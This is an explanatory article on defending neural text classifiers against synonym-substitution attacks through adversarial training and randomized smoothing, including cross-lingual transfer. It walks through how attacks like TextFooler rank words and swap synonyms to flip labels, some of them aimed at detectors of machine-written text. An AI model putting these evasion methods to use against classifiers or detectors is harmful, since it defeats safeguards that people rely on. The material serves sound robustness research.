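# Adversarial training and synonym-based randomized smoothing for text classifiers, and how far the robustness carries across languages

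## What are these methods meant to protect a text classifier from?

A text classifier sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or spam and legitimate email. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and the good ones are right about nine times out of ten on tasks like these. But many change their answer when someone replaces a few words with synonyms, even though a human reader would still give the original label. A text changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, while its meaning stays the same, is called an adversarial example.

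Adversarial training and randomized smoothing are two defences. At each step, adversarial training searches for the worst small change to each input and trains the classifier on the altered input. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an input, and the most common label becomes the final answer. In the version for text discussed here, the alterations are random swaps of similar words. Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, used both methods for a different purpose. They trained on English and tested whether the classifier became more accurate in languages for which it had no labelled examples.

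### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so a neural text classifier first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the word. The sentiment classifier that Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained on film reviews in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* uses embeddings of 300 numbers. Given the sentence "The acting was terrible," the network processes the four vectors in order, averages its outputs over all positions and computes a score for each label. The classifier then chooses the label with the higher score, so if "negative" gets 0.95 and "positive" 0.05, it labels the sentence negative.

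Words with similar uses tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so a network that has learned something about "terrible" usually treats "awful" similarly. But ordinary training doesn't enforce this. It rewards the network for labeling the training sentences correctly, and a nearby vector that never appeared in them can still fall on the wrong side of the boundary between the two labels.

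BERT, the Google model behind many of the results below, splits rare words into pieces and computes a vector for each piece that depends on the rest of the sentence. It first learns from a large body of unlabelled text, which is called pretraining. A shorter second phase of training, usually called fine-tuning, then adapts it to the labelled task.

### How a synonym attack proceeds

Alzantot and colleagues give an example of what an attacker can do. Their classifier rated a review that complained of "terrible acting" as negative with 78% confidence. After they changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", the classifier rated the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

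The attack that most later work uses as its yardstick is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced. The attacker needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to submit text and see the scores that come back. The first step ranks the words by importance. The attack deletes one word at a time and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

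importance of word *i* = *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without word *i*),

where *F* is the score of the correct label and *X* the sentence. (If the deletion already flips the answer, the formula adds the rise in the new label's score.) Very common words such as "the" drop out of the ranking, because replacing them would wreck the grammar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting "acting" from the example sentence lowers the score for "negative" from 0.95 to 0.93, while deleting "terrible" lowers it to 0.55. The attack then starts with "terrible". It looks up the synonym set, the listed words that may replace it, and discards candidates with a different part of speech. It also discards any that make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. It then tries the remaining candidates. If "awful" gives 0.90 and "horrific" gives 0.60,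 neither flips the answer, so the attack keeps "horrific", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "acting". The attack stops once a candidate flips the answer. If several do, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

Alzantot and colleagues instead keep a population of 60 altered versions of a review, combine the most damaging ones, add further swaps and repeat for up to 20 rounds, changing at most 20% of the words. The attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews they tried. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Whether individual listed synonyms keep the meaning is harder to establish, and a later section discusses it.

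Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the attacker's search for damaging changes. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by their ranking, leaving the rest of the procedure intact, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, found a wider gap on Yelp reviews. A recurrent network scored 94.7% on clean text, 94.5% on randomly corrupted text and 33.2% on text altered by their search. A classifier can therefore look quite stable under random noise and still be highly vulnerable to an attacker who searches for inputs it misclassifies.

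Kuleshov and colleagues also offer an explanation. A language has a very large vocabulary and any training set is finite, so many words will correlate with one label by accident. A rare word that happened to appear in three positive reviews carries a little positive weight, whatever it means. An attacker who can try thousands of swaps will find these words. This explanation is plausible for simple models built on word counts, but it can be only a partial one for pretrained encoders such as BERT, which learn a good deal about rare words during pretraining.

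### Where the synonyms come from

Attackers and defenders mostly build their synonym sets automatically, in three stages. They usually start from GloVe, a collection of word vectors computed from how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. GloVe gives sensible neighbours for most words, but it also places antonyms close together because they occur in almost the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attacker using that list would turn a complaint about prices into praise and count the changed label as a success.

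Their remedy, counter-fitting, is the second stage. It takes the finished vectors and shifts them so as to minimise a sum of three costs, with the distance between two vectors defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

- For each known pair of antonyms, a cost of max(0, 1 − distance), which vanishes once the two vectors stand at right angles or further apart.
- For each known pair of synonyms, a cost equal to their distance, which pulls them together.
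- For each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start, a cost for any increase in their distance, which keeps the rest of the space roughly as it was.

The three terms in the objective have equal weight. The known pairs come from two English resources, the dictionary-like database WordNet and a large collection of paraphrases, which together supplied 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer includes antonyms, though "afford" is not really a synonym.

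The third stage removes neighbours that are too far away, using a threshold that varies between papers. Alzantot and colleagues take at most eight neighbours within a fixed distance, and a language model then keeps the four that fit the context best. Jin and colleagues take up to 50 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which brought randomized smoothing to synonym substitution, sets the minimum at 0.8. The starting vectors can differ too, since the best-scoring set that Mrkšić released with the counter-fitting code starts from Paragram vectors, not GloVe. Two studies that report robustness to "synonym substitution" may therefore have tested against rather different attackers.

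Ye and colleagues write *S*ₓ for the synonym set of a word *x*, which includes *x* itself. They let the attacker replace up to *R* words of a sentence, each with any member of its set, and mostly study the hardest case, in which every word may change at once. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms for each word then has 9²⁰ versions, about 12 quintillion, so nobody can show that a classifier is safe by testing them all.

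### How large the problem is

Ye and colleagues motivated their defence with a result that is now dated but still a good benchmark. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, BERT classified 91% of clean test reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under the attack of Jin and colleagues. The attack success rate, meaning the share of correctly classified inputs whose answer the attack changes, was therefore about 78%. Jin and colleagues had reported a fall from 90.9% to 13.6% for the same model, dataset and attack, a success rate of 85%, after changing only 6.1% of the words on average. The gap between the two runs shows that such figures are not precise to the decimal point.

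Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer models still have this problem, although none of them repeats the 2020 test exactly. The largest recent drop is in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), where a new attack cut a pretrained classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% in the best case. An older attack, BAE, cut it to 27.6%. The comparison somewhat favors the new attack, which changes nearly twice as many words. The new attack also picks replacements that fit the surrounding words but don't have to mean the same as the originals. In the paper's example, "grapes" becomes "apples". Some of the 71-point drop therefore probably comes from replacements that aren't close synonyms.

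Synonym replacement is difficult even for defended systems. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) reports on a detector of AI-written text built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, and trained on both original and attacked texts. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it catches 69.6% of machine-written ones after synonym replacement. In a competition on the same kind of detection, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), synonym swaps were among the three attacks entrants found hardest to withstand, even though they had the code that generated them. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reviews earlier work reporting that large language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable.

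### A classifier in a language it has no labels for

Nearly all of the attacks above target English classifiers, and labelled training data is far more plentiful in English than in most languages. Multilingual encoders such as mBERT (the multilingual version of BERT) and XLM-R offer a way around the shortage of labels. They are pretrained on unlabelled text in many languages and give words with similar meanings similar embeddings, even across languages. Huang and colleagues give the example of "this", "ceci" and "这", whose embeddings lie near one another. A developer can therefore fine-tune the encoder on English examples alone and apply the classifier directly to French or Chinese. This is called zero-shot transfer because it uses no labelled examples in the new language.

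An "unseen" language here is one with no labelled examples for the task. The encoder has usually still processed unlabelled text in that language during pretraining. Without that text, there would be no reason to expect the encoder to represent a French word close to its English counterpart. Results on unseen languages are therefore weak evidence about languages that were missing from pretraining altogether.

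Even among the languages the encoder was trained on, embeddings match imperfectly, and accuracy drops. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on English examples to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It scored 82.3% in English, 73.7% in French and 50.0% in Swahili. Random guessing would score about 33%.

Their central observation is that a failure of this kind has the same form as an adversarial example. Write *E* for the embeddings of an English sentence and *E* + *δ* for those of its French translation. If *δ* is small but the classifier gives a different answer for *E* + *δ*, the translation has had the same effect as an attack. A classifier that tolerates small shifts in its input should therefore cope better with French. The analogy is limited because an attacker searches for the most harmful *δ*, whereas the *δ* from translation depends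 on the two languages and isn't chosen to fool the classifier.

### Three quantities to keep apart

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a guarantee that no allowed substitution changes the answer. This is a stronger claim than surviving an attack, since an attack such as TextFooler may miss a combination of substitutions that would change the answer. Randomized smoothing provides the guarantee only for swaps from the listed synonym sets. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's list, when a real attacker has no reason to keep to it. A certificate for an English review also does not extend to other reviews or to its own French translation.

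Accuracy transfer means that training in one language raises clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs classified correctly, in an unseen language. Huang and colleagues aimed for this, and their claim does not involve an attacker.

Resistance transfer means that training in one language lowers the attack success rate in an unseen language. Testing it requires attacking the classifier in the unseen language, using a synonym list for that language or some substitute.

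Robust training on English could raise a classifier's clean accuracy in French without making it more resistant to attack there, or the reverse. For example, training might move misclassified French sentences just across the decision line to the correct side, where a single French synonym can push them back. The choice of measure therefore matters, because accuracy under attack can rise with clean accuracy alone. Suppose that robust training on English raises clean accuracy in French from 80% to 84%, and that an attack in French succeeds against 75% of the correctly classified sentences both before and after. Accuracy under attack then rises from 20% to 21%, although the attack's success rate has not changed.

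## How does adversarial training harden a text classifier?

Ordinary training lowers a classifier's loss, a number that is small when the correct label gets a high score and large when it gets a low one. The loss covers only the training sentences as written, so a wrong answer one synonym away costs the classifier nothing. Adversarial training makes it costly by computing the loss on altered inputs. (Language-adversarial training, despite its name, is a different method, and a later section covers it.)

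### The min-max objective

Let *E* stand for the embeddings of a training sentence, *y* for its correct label, *θ* for the classifier's weights and *L* for the loss. Adversarial training looks for

min over *θ* of the average, across training sentences, of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*E* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ].

The inner maximization represents the attacker, which holds the weights fixed and searches within a chosen radius *ε* for the shift *δ* that makes the loss largest. The outer minimization represents the defender, which holds that shift fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training alternates between the two because the worst shift changes whenever the weights do.

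If the inner maximization could be solved exactly, a low worst-case loss would prove that no shift within the radius can flip the classifier's answer. But a neural network's loss varies irregularly with *δ*, so training has to rely on approximate searches that can miss a damaging shift. Adversarial training of this kind therefore offers no certificate, even for the sentences used in training.

The objective also assumes that the label *y* stays correct everywhere within radius *ε*. If *ε* were large enough to move "terrible" to "superb", training would penalise the classifier for predicting the correct label.

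### Finding the worst shift

The usual search starts from the gradient *g*, which records how fast the loss rises as each number in *E* increases. Close to *E*, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line:

*L*(*E* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*E*) + *g* · *δ*,

where *g* · *δ* means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The first term does not depend on *δ*, so the attacker only has to make *g* · *δ* as large as the radius allows. The answer depends on how one measures the size of a shift.

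Under the L2 norm, size means ordinary length. The product *g* · *δ* equals the length of *g* times the length of *δ* times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when *δ* points the same way as *g* and uses the full radius:

*δ* = *ε* *g* / ‖*g*‖₂, which raises the loss by about *ε*‖*g*‖₂.

Under the L-infinity norm, size means the largest change to any single number, so every number may move by up to *ε* independently of the rest. Each product *gᵢδᵢ* is largest when *δᵢ* has size *ε* and the same sign as *gᵢ*:

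*δ* = *ε* sign(*g*), which raises the loss by about *ε* times the sum of the absolute values in *g*.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the L2 version of adversarial training to text. Their formula has a minus sign because it uses the gradient of the correct label's log-probability, which the attacker wants to lower.

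Either formula is a single step, and it is exact only if the loss really is a straight line. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so a stronger search takes several shorter steps of size *α* and recomputes the gradient after each:

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *δ*ₜ + *α* *g*(*δ*ₜ) / ‖*g*(*δ*ₜ)‖₂ ).

The projection Π leaves the shift unchanged if its length is at most *ε* and otherwise shrinks it to length *ε*. The L-infinity version adds *α* sign(*g*) at each step and trims any entry that has moved further than *ε* back to that limit. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent, or PGD.

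### An example with two numbers

Suppose a classifier represents a sentence by two numbers, *E* = (0.6, 0.4), and has weights (2, −1). The score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. A score above zero means "positive", which is the correct label for this sentence. The attacker wants to lower the score, which raises the loss, so the gradient of the loss points opposite the weights, along (−2, 1).

With *ε* = 0.3, the worst L-infinity shift lowers the first number by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3. The input becomes (0.3, 0.7), the score becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the label flips. The worst L2 shift moves the input a distance of 0.3 along (−2, 1), or about (−0.27, 0.13). The score falls by 0.67 to about 0.13, and the label doesn't change. The same *ε* allows a larger movement in the L-infinity case, where the shift has a Euclidean length of 0.42 rather than 0.3.

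Random noise is much less likely to flip the label. Suppose each number moves by an amount drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. The label flips only if twice the first change minus the second is below −0.8. The shifts that do this form a triangle in one corner of the square of possible shifts. The triangle has an area of 0.0025 and the square has an area of 0.36, so the noise flips the label about 0.7% of the time.

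The gap between random and adversarial shifts widens as the number of dimensions grows. Miyato and colleagues point out that in a high-dimensional space a random vector is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it hardly changes the loss. A 20-word sentence with 300 numbers per word has 6,000 dimensions, so a random shift typically has only about 1/77 of its length along the gradient, whereas the adversarial shift has all of it. In their experiments, every form of adversarial training gave lower test error than every form of training with random noise.

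The same small classifier also illustrates the outer half. Suppose training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a learning rate (the factor that scales each weight update) of 0.5. One update on the clean input changes the weights to (2.09, −0.94). The clean score rises to 0.88, but the worst L-infinity shift still lowers it to −0.03. One update on the attacked input (0.3, 0.7) instead gives weights of (2.08, −0.82), a clean score of 0.92 and a worst-case score of 0.05. The attack worked partly by raising the second number, and this update moved that number's weight closer to zero.

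### Shifting embeddings or substituting words

Two families of methods apply this idea to text. The first shifts the embeddings by the formulas above and never produces an altered sentence. The second runs an attack that swaps words and trains the classifier on the resulting sentences.

A shifted embedding need not correspond to any word. A vocabulary of 30,000 words occupies only 30,000 points in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and the gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, which is almost never exactly towards another word. The shift can also differ between occurrences of a word, so two uses of "terrible" in one review may end up at different points.

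Miyato and colleagues noted that an attacker who can only submit text cannot supply such a vector, so they presented their method purely as a way to make the classifier more accurate. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, also aimed for accuracy on clean text, as did Huang and colleagues when they trained on English for use in other languages. FreeLB, a multi-step method, raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

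Training a classifier to resist shifted embeddings also covers synonyms, but only those whose embeddings lie within the radius *ε*, however thoroughly the training searches inside it. Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker on embeddings as strictly stronger than one limited to text, because the former can make changes that no choice of words produces, but this holds only for synonyms within that radius.

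Substituting real words avoids this gap but creates others. In an early attempt in 2018, Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial reviews against their trained classifier, added them to the 25,000 ordinary reviews and trained a new classifier from scratch. The new classifier labelled nearly all the added reviews correctly but was no more resistant to attacks on test reviews than the old one. They attributed the failure to the variety of changes their attack can make. Another likely reason is that the 1,000 reviews targeted the old classifier's weaknesses, while the new one had different weaknesses.

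In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) trained a classifier for one ordinary pass through the data, then attacked it before each of three further passes to generate new adversarial versions of about 20% of the training set. They trained on the original and altered texts together, weighting the two losses equally. Their attack, A2T, takes replacement words from counter-fitted word vectors, as TextFooler does. On IMDB film reviews, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 12.7%. On SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 53.3% to 15.6%.

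### The 2021 benchmark

Each of these papers used different attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences under the same rules, all with BERT as the classifier. The attacker could change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review or 30% in the much shorter AG News articles, could consider at most 50 candidates per word, and had a limited number of queries. The attacker's synonyms came from the counter-fitted vectors, and defences that needed a synonym list used a different one.

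For each attack, the IMDB results show the percentage of 1,000 test reviews that the classifier still labelled correctly. TextFooler and TextBugger find replacement words using word vectors, and BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose them.

| Training method | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked sentences added to the data | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
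| PGD on embeddings | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper, drops the projection and uses more steps. Without the projection, the shift can grow with every step, up to the number of steps times the step size. With PGD on AG News, widening the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 43.6%, and widening it to 1 added little more. Clean accuracy stayed near 95% throughout. These results fit the objection that a small radius does not reach the synonyms. Against BERT-Attack, widening the radius from 0.01 to 1 raised accuracy from 31.5% to 45.3% with PGD but did not help FreeLB, which scored 43.6% at the smallest radius and 42.5% at the largest.

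The gains on IMDB come from real resistance, because TextFooler's success rate fell from 88.8% to 51.0% while clean accuracy barely changed. The attack still flipped about half of the reviews that the best defence had got right, under limits that a real attacker could ignore. Embedding-level training was not best on every dataset. On AG News, adding attacked sentences to the training data gave 38.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 31.6% for ordinary FreeLB. That comparison favours the added sentences, since generating them requires knowing an attack algorithm in advance.

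### Attacks that training did not include

Yoo and Qi tested their classifiers on four published attacks that were not used in training. Success rates fell in 59 of 64 comparisons, but often by very little. TextFooler's success rate against BERT dropped from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on the short film reviews of the MR dataset, and it rose from 55.9% to 57.9% on Yelp. The large improvements against A2T, the attack used in training, therefore overstated the classifiers' robustness to other attacks.

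Testing a classifier on old attacks is equally misleading. Yoo and Qi tested an adversarially trained BERT on sentences that had fooled ordinary BERT. On MR, it labelled 57.6% of the old TextFooler sentences correctly, but new TextFooler attacks on the trained classifier still succeeded 90.6% of the time. Training had fixed weaknesses that the old sentences exploited, but the new search found others.

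Robustness also depends on whether the defender trains with the attacker's synonym list. Dirichlet neighbourhood ensemble (DNE) trains over the whole region spanned by the embeddings of a word's listed synonyms. In the 2021 benchmark, it kept 28.7% accuracy against TextFooler on AG News, and 44.9% when trained with the attacker's own list. Published figures that assume a shared list therefore describe a favourable case for the defender.

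More recent evidence comes mainly from detectors of machine-written text, which are classifiers with two labels, "human" and "machine". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, built a training method for them called GREATER, which combines the two families. Its attacker cannot look inside the detector, so it uses a second, openly available model as a stand-in. It works as follows:

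1. A small scoring network estimates which words matter most to the decision.
2. The attacker shifts the embeddings of those words with one gradient step on the stand-in model.
3. The stand-in model converts the shifted vectors back into real candidate words, and the attacker keeps those with the same part of speech.
4. The attacker substitutes candidates one at a time until the detector's answer flips, then undoes every swap that turns out to be unnecessary.

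The detector trains on both the original and the altered text, and it updates in the same training step as the model that alters the text. When Li and colleagues instead trained the GREATER detector on a fixed set of altered texts, paraphrasing attacks still succeeded 34.1% of the time after six passes through the data, compared with 3.5% under joint updating. This is the most direct support for the suspicion that the 2018 experiment failed partly because its examples never changed.

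Across 16 kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 45.2% against an undefended detector to 5.5% against GREATER, an adversarially trained one. TextFooler's success rate fell from 72.3% to 6.1%, although it was not used in training. The paper reports a lead of 0.67 points over the best competitor, OUTFOX, but this understates the result because OUTFOX was tested only on the simpler text alterations. On those alone, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against GREATER and 6.2% against OUTFOX. GREATER's own attacker still succeeded 46.1% of the time against the detector trained to resist it.

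In the same comparison, adversarial training protected detectors mainly against the kind of attack they were trained on. Training on texts with small edits cut the success rate of such edits from 34.7% to 4.6%, but paraphrasing still succeeded 54.7% of the time. Against a detector trained on paraphrases, paraphrasing succeeded 6.3% of the time and small edits 32.3%. Neither kind of training helped much against TextFooler, which still succeeded against both detectors about 70% of the time.

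Embedding-level training did poorly here. Virtual adversarial training, which is related to the 2016 method but needs no labels, cut average attack success only from 45.2% to 42.9%. TAVAT, a version that adjusts the shift word by word, raised it to 48.3%, although it had nearly tripled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark. The two tests used different tasks and base models, and Li and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper. A radius that suited film reviews may have been wrong for this task, so the result doesn't show that embedding-level training works poorly in general.

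### Effects on clean accuracy

Adversarial training often doesn't lower a text classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. In Yoo and Qi's experiments, training with A2T raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 94.0% to 94.5% and lowered it on SNLI from 90.3% to 90.2%. Image classifiers lose a good deal of accuracy on clean images when trained adversarially, and Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10 points on one standard dataset and 15 on another.

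Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy when the replacement words are bad or the search runs too long. Yoo and Qi also trained with a variant of A2T in which BERT proposes the substitutes, and accuracy on SNLI fell to 87.9%. BERT suggests words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning, so some altered sentences probably carried the wrong label. In the 2021 benchmark, searching past five steps lowered clean accuracy, but resistance kept improving up to 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for the matching variant of PGD.

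Adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy when training data is scarce. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained detectors of machine-written text on 32 to 256 labelled examples, using four datasets and three random draws of the training examples. With 32 examples, the adversarial training method GREATER averaged 71.7% clean accuracy across the datasets, against 82.3% for a plain classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. With 256 examples, GREATER was slightly ahead, at 96.0% against 94.9%. The results with 32 examples varied widely between draws, but the pattern makes sense, because a classifier that has barely learned the task gains little from training on its hardest cases.

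Duan and colleagues propose a remedy called REACT. Its attacker is a language model that rewrites a passage to look more human. Its guide is two earlier texts, the one that a stand-in detector rates most human and the one it rates most machine-like. The detector trains on both originals and rewrites, with less weight on the rewrites. An extra loss term pulls the internal representations of a text and its rewrite together when their labels match and pushes them apart when the labels differ.

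REACT averaged 93.6% clean accuracy over all settings, compared with 88.4% for plain RoBERTa and 87.2% for GREATER. Four attacks succeeded against it 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 points less often than against the best rival in each setting. The extra text from the language model may have contributed as much to the gain in accuracy as the adversarial search did. The attacks were light editing, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and rewriting to sound human, so Duan and colleagues provide little evidence about synonym substitution. Their rewriting attack pushed earlier adversarially trained detectors, including GREATER, close to chance when they had trained on 64 examples. GREATER had done well against unfamiliar attacks after training on 8,000 texts, so the difference could come from the new attack, the smaller training set, or both.

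### Computing cost and model size

A search with *K* steps needs *K* forward and backward passes through the network for each batch, where ordinary training needs one. Zhu and colleagues put the increase in running time at about tenfold for standard multi-step training. FreeLB offsets some of this because each pass that computes a gradient for the shift also gives a gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. It averages these weight gradients and applies them in one update. FreeLB still makes *K* passes, so it saves computation compared with PGD but not compared with ordinary training.

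Searching over real words takes longer. Yoo and Qi needed 17,268 seconds to run TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews. They cut this to 5,988 seconds by ranking the words with a single gradient computation, instead of deleting them one at a time as TextFooler does, and by using a smaller model to check that the meaning is preserved. At that speed, attacking 4,000 reviews, 20% of their IMDB training set, takes more than six and a half hours for each pass through the data, not counting failed attempts. Attacking more reviews would not necessarily have helped, because resistance to attack was highest at around 20%.

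It is less certain how the benefit depends on model size, meaning the number of adjustable weights. Li and colleagues trained GREATER on seven more base models and measured how often a paraphrasing attack succeeded before and after training.

| Base model | Parameters (millions) | Undefended (%) | With GREATER (%) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT Base | 12 | 63.6 | 35.6 | 44% |
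| ALBERT Large | 18 | 97.1 | 43.4 | 55% |
| DeBERTa Base | 86 | 23.0 | 4.1 | 82% |
| RoBERTa Base | 125 | 81.9 | 15.3 | 81% |
| DeBERTa Large | 304 | 51.7 | 10.3 | 80% |
| RoBERTa Large | 355 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 82% |
| XLM-RoBERTa Large | 561 | 82.0 | 1.7 | 98% |

The smallest models gained least and the largest gained most, but size may not be the reason. The large versions of DeBERTa and RoBERTa have about three times as many parameters as the base versions, yet the relative reduction in vulnerability is practically the same. The differences between families may therefore come from how each model was built and pretrained. Size does not predict vulnerability before the defence either, since the larger RoBERTa was much harder to fool than the smaller one and the larger DeBERTa much easier. All seven models are small by current standards, so a classifier built on a large language model could behave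 differently.

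## How does randomized smoothing with synonyms work, and what does it guarantee?

Randomized smoothing can rule out successful attacks that swap words for synonyms on a fixed list. Adversarial training can't, because some untried combination of synonyms might still succeed. In randomized smoothing, the classifier votes on many altered copies of the text. An attacker who swaps a few words affects only some of those copies, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

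SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, is a version of randomized smoothing for synonyms. It works with any classifier because it needs only the labels the classifier gives to input text.

### Two lists for every word

SAFER uses two sets for each word *x*, the synonym set *S*ₓ available to the attacker and the perturbation set *P*ₓ from which the defence draws random replacements. Ye and colleagues build *P*ₓ by following chains of synonyms from *x*, such as "terrible" to "awful" to "dreadful", and collecting every word they reach. They keep the *K* words closest to *x* (*K* = 100 by default), or all of them if there are fewer than *K*.

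The defence makes a random copy of a sentence by independently replacing each word with a member of its perturbation set, chosen uniformly at random. The set includes the original word, so a word sometimes stays unchanged. The vote share of label *c*, written *g*(*X*, *c*), is the probability that the underlying classifier gives the label *c* to a random copy of sentence *X*. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share.

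Many of the 100 words in a perturbation set are only loosely related to the original, so the copies often read badly. Ye and colleagues accept this because a wide perturbation set makes the vote harder to change. When the attacker changes "terrible" to "awful", the defence draws from the perturbation set of "awful" instead. If the two sets share 90 of their 100 words, the swap can change only a tenth of the draws at that position. Sets of only the five nearest words would probably have a smaller share of their words in common, so the same swap would affect more of the copies.

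In some clusters, the chains reach fewer than *K* words. All the words in such a cluster have the same perturbation set, so swapping one for another does not change the vote.

### How far an attacker can move the vote

For each word, Ye and colleagues compute the overlap in the worst case, over all the synonyms that the attacker could choose:

*q*ₓ = min over *x*′ in *S*ₓ of |*P*ₓ ∩ *P*ₓ′| / |*P*ₓ|.

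The vertical bars count the words in a set. If the attacker may change up to *R* words, the defence takes the *R* smallest overlaps in the sentence, multiplies them and subtracts the product from one:

*q*_X = 1 − (product of the *R* smallest *q*ₓ).

The paper's main theorem is that no allowed substitution can change any label's vote share by more than *q*_X. The proof uses an optimization argument, but the reason is easy to see by comparing the copies of the original sentence *X* with the copies of an attacked sentence *X*′.

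1. The copies of *X* are all the sentences that take one word from each perturbation set, and they are equally likely. The same holds for *X*′.
2. At a position that the attacker changed, at least a share *q*ₓ of the possible words appears in both perturbation sets. At every other position the two sets are identical.
3. The share of copies that *X* and *X*′ have in common is therefore the product of the overlaps at the changed positions. The attacker makes it smallest by changing the *R* words with the smallest overlaps, which leaves at least 1 − *q*_X.
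4. The classifier gives each common copy the same label as before. Each also counts equally in both votes, because the perturbation sets of a word and its synonym have the same size.
5. Only the remaining copies, at most a share *q*_X, can vote differently.

In the worst case, every copy that the attacker removed had voted for the correct label *y*, and every copy that takes its place votes for the runner-up *y*_B. The correct label then loses *q*_X of the vote and the runner-up gains *q*_X, so the lead shrinks by 2*q*_X. An input passes the test if its lead is larger than that:

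*g*(*X*, *y*) − *g*(*X*, *y*_B) − 2*q*_X > 0.

This condition can be checked using only the original sentence and the word lists, without examining the quintillions of versions an attacker could write.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the copies of a review vote "negative", the correct label, and 5% vote "positive". Five words in the review have synonyms, each with an overlap of 0.9, and the attacker may change all five. Then

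*q*_X = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41,

and the lead of 0.90 exceeds 2*q*_X = 0.82. The test certifies the review. In the worst case the vote narrows to 54% against 46%, which "negative" still wins.

With a sixth such word, *q*_X = 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47 and 2*q*_X = 0.94, which exceeds the lead. The worst-case vote is 48% against 52%, so the test does not certify the review. An attack that flips the answer may or may not exist.

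The example also shows that the condition is hard to meet for long texts. Even if every copy voted "negative", the test would fail with seven such words, because 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52 and the correct label's share of the vote could fall below half. Li and colleagues report that IMDB reviews average 208 words, and a review of that length needs an average overlap above 0.996 if every word may change. So most words in a certified review must either have no listed synonyms or share nearly their whole perturbation set with the synonyms they have.

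### In what sense the bound is tight

Ye and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight when only the vote shares are known. For any pair of vote shares on *X*, they construct a classifier that has exactly those shares and reaches the worst case on some allowed sentence *X*′. Roughly, it gives the correct label to copies that only *X* can produce and the runner-up to copies that only *X*′ can produce. The vote shares alone aren't enough to rule out this classifier, so they can't support a better bound.

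A trained network's votes are unlikely to follow this worst-case pattern, so the smoothed classifier probably withstands attacks on many inputs that it fails to certify. Certified accuracy is therefore best read as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Raising that bound requires a different kind of noise or more information about the classifier.

### Estimating the votes

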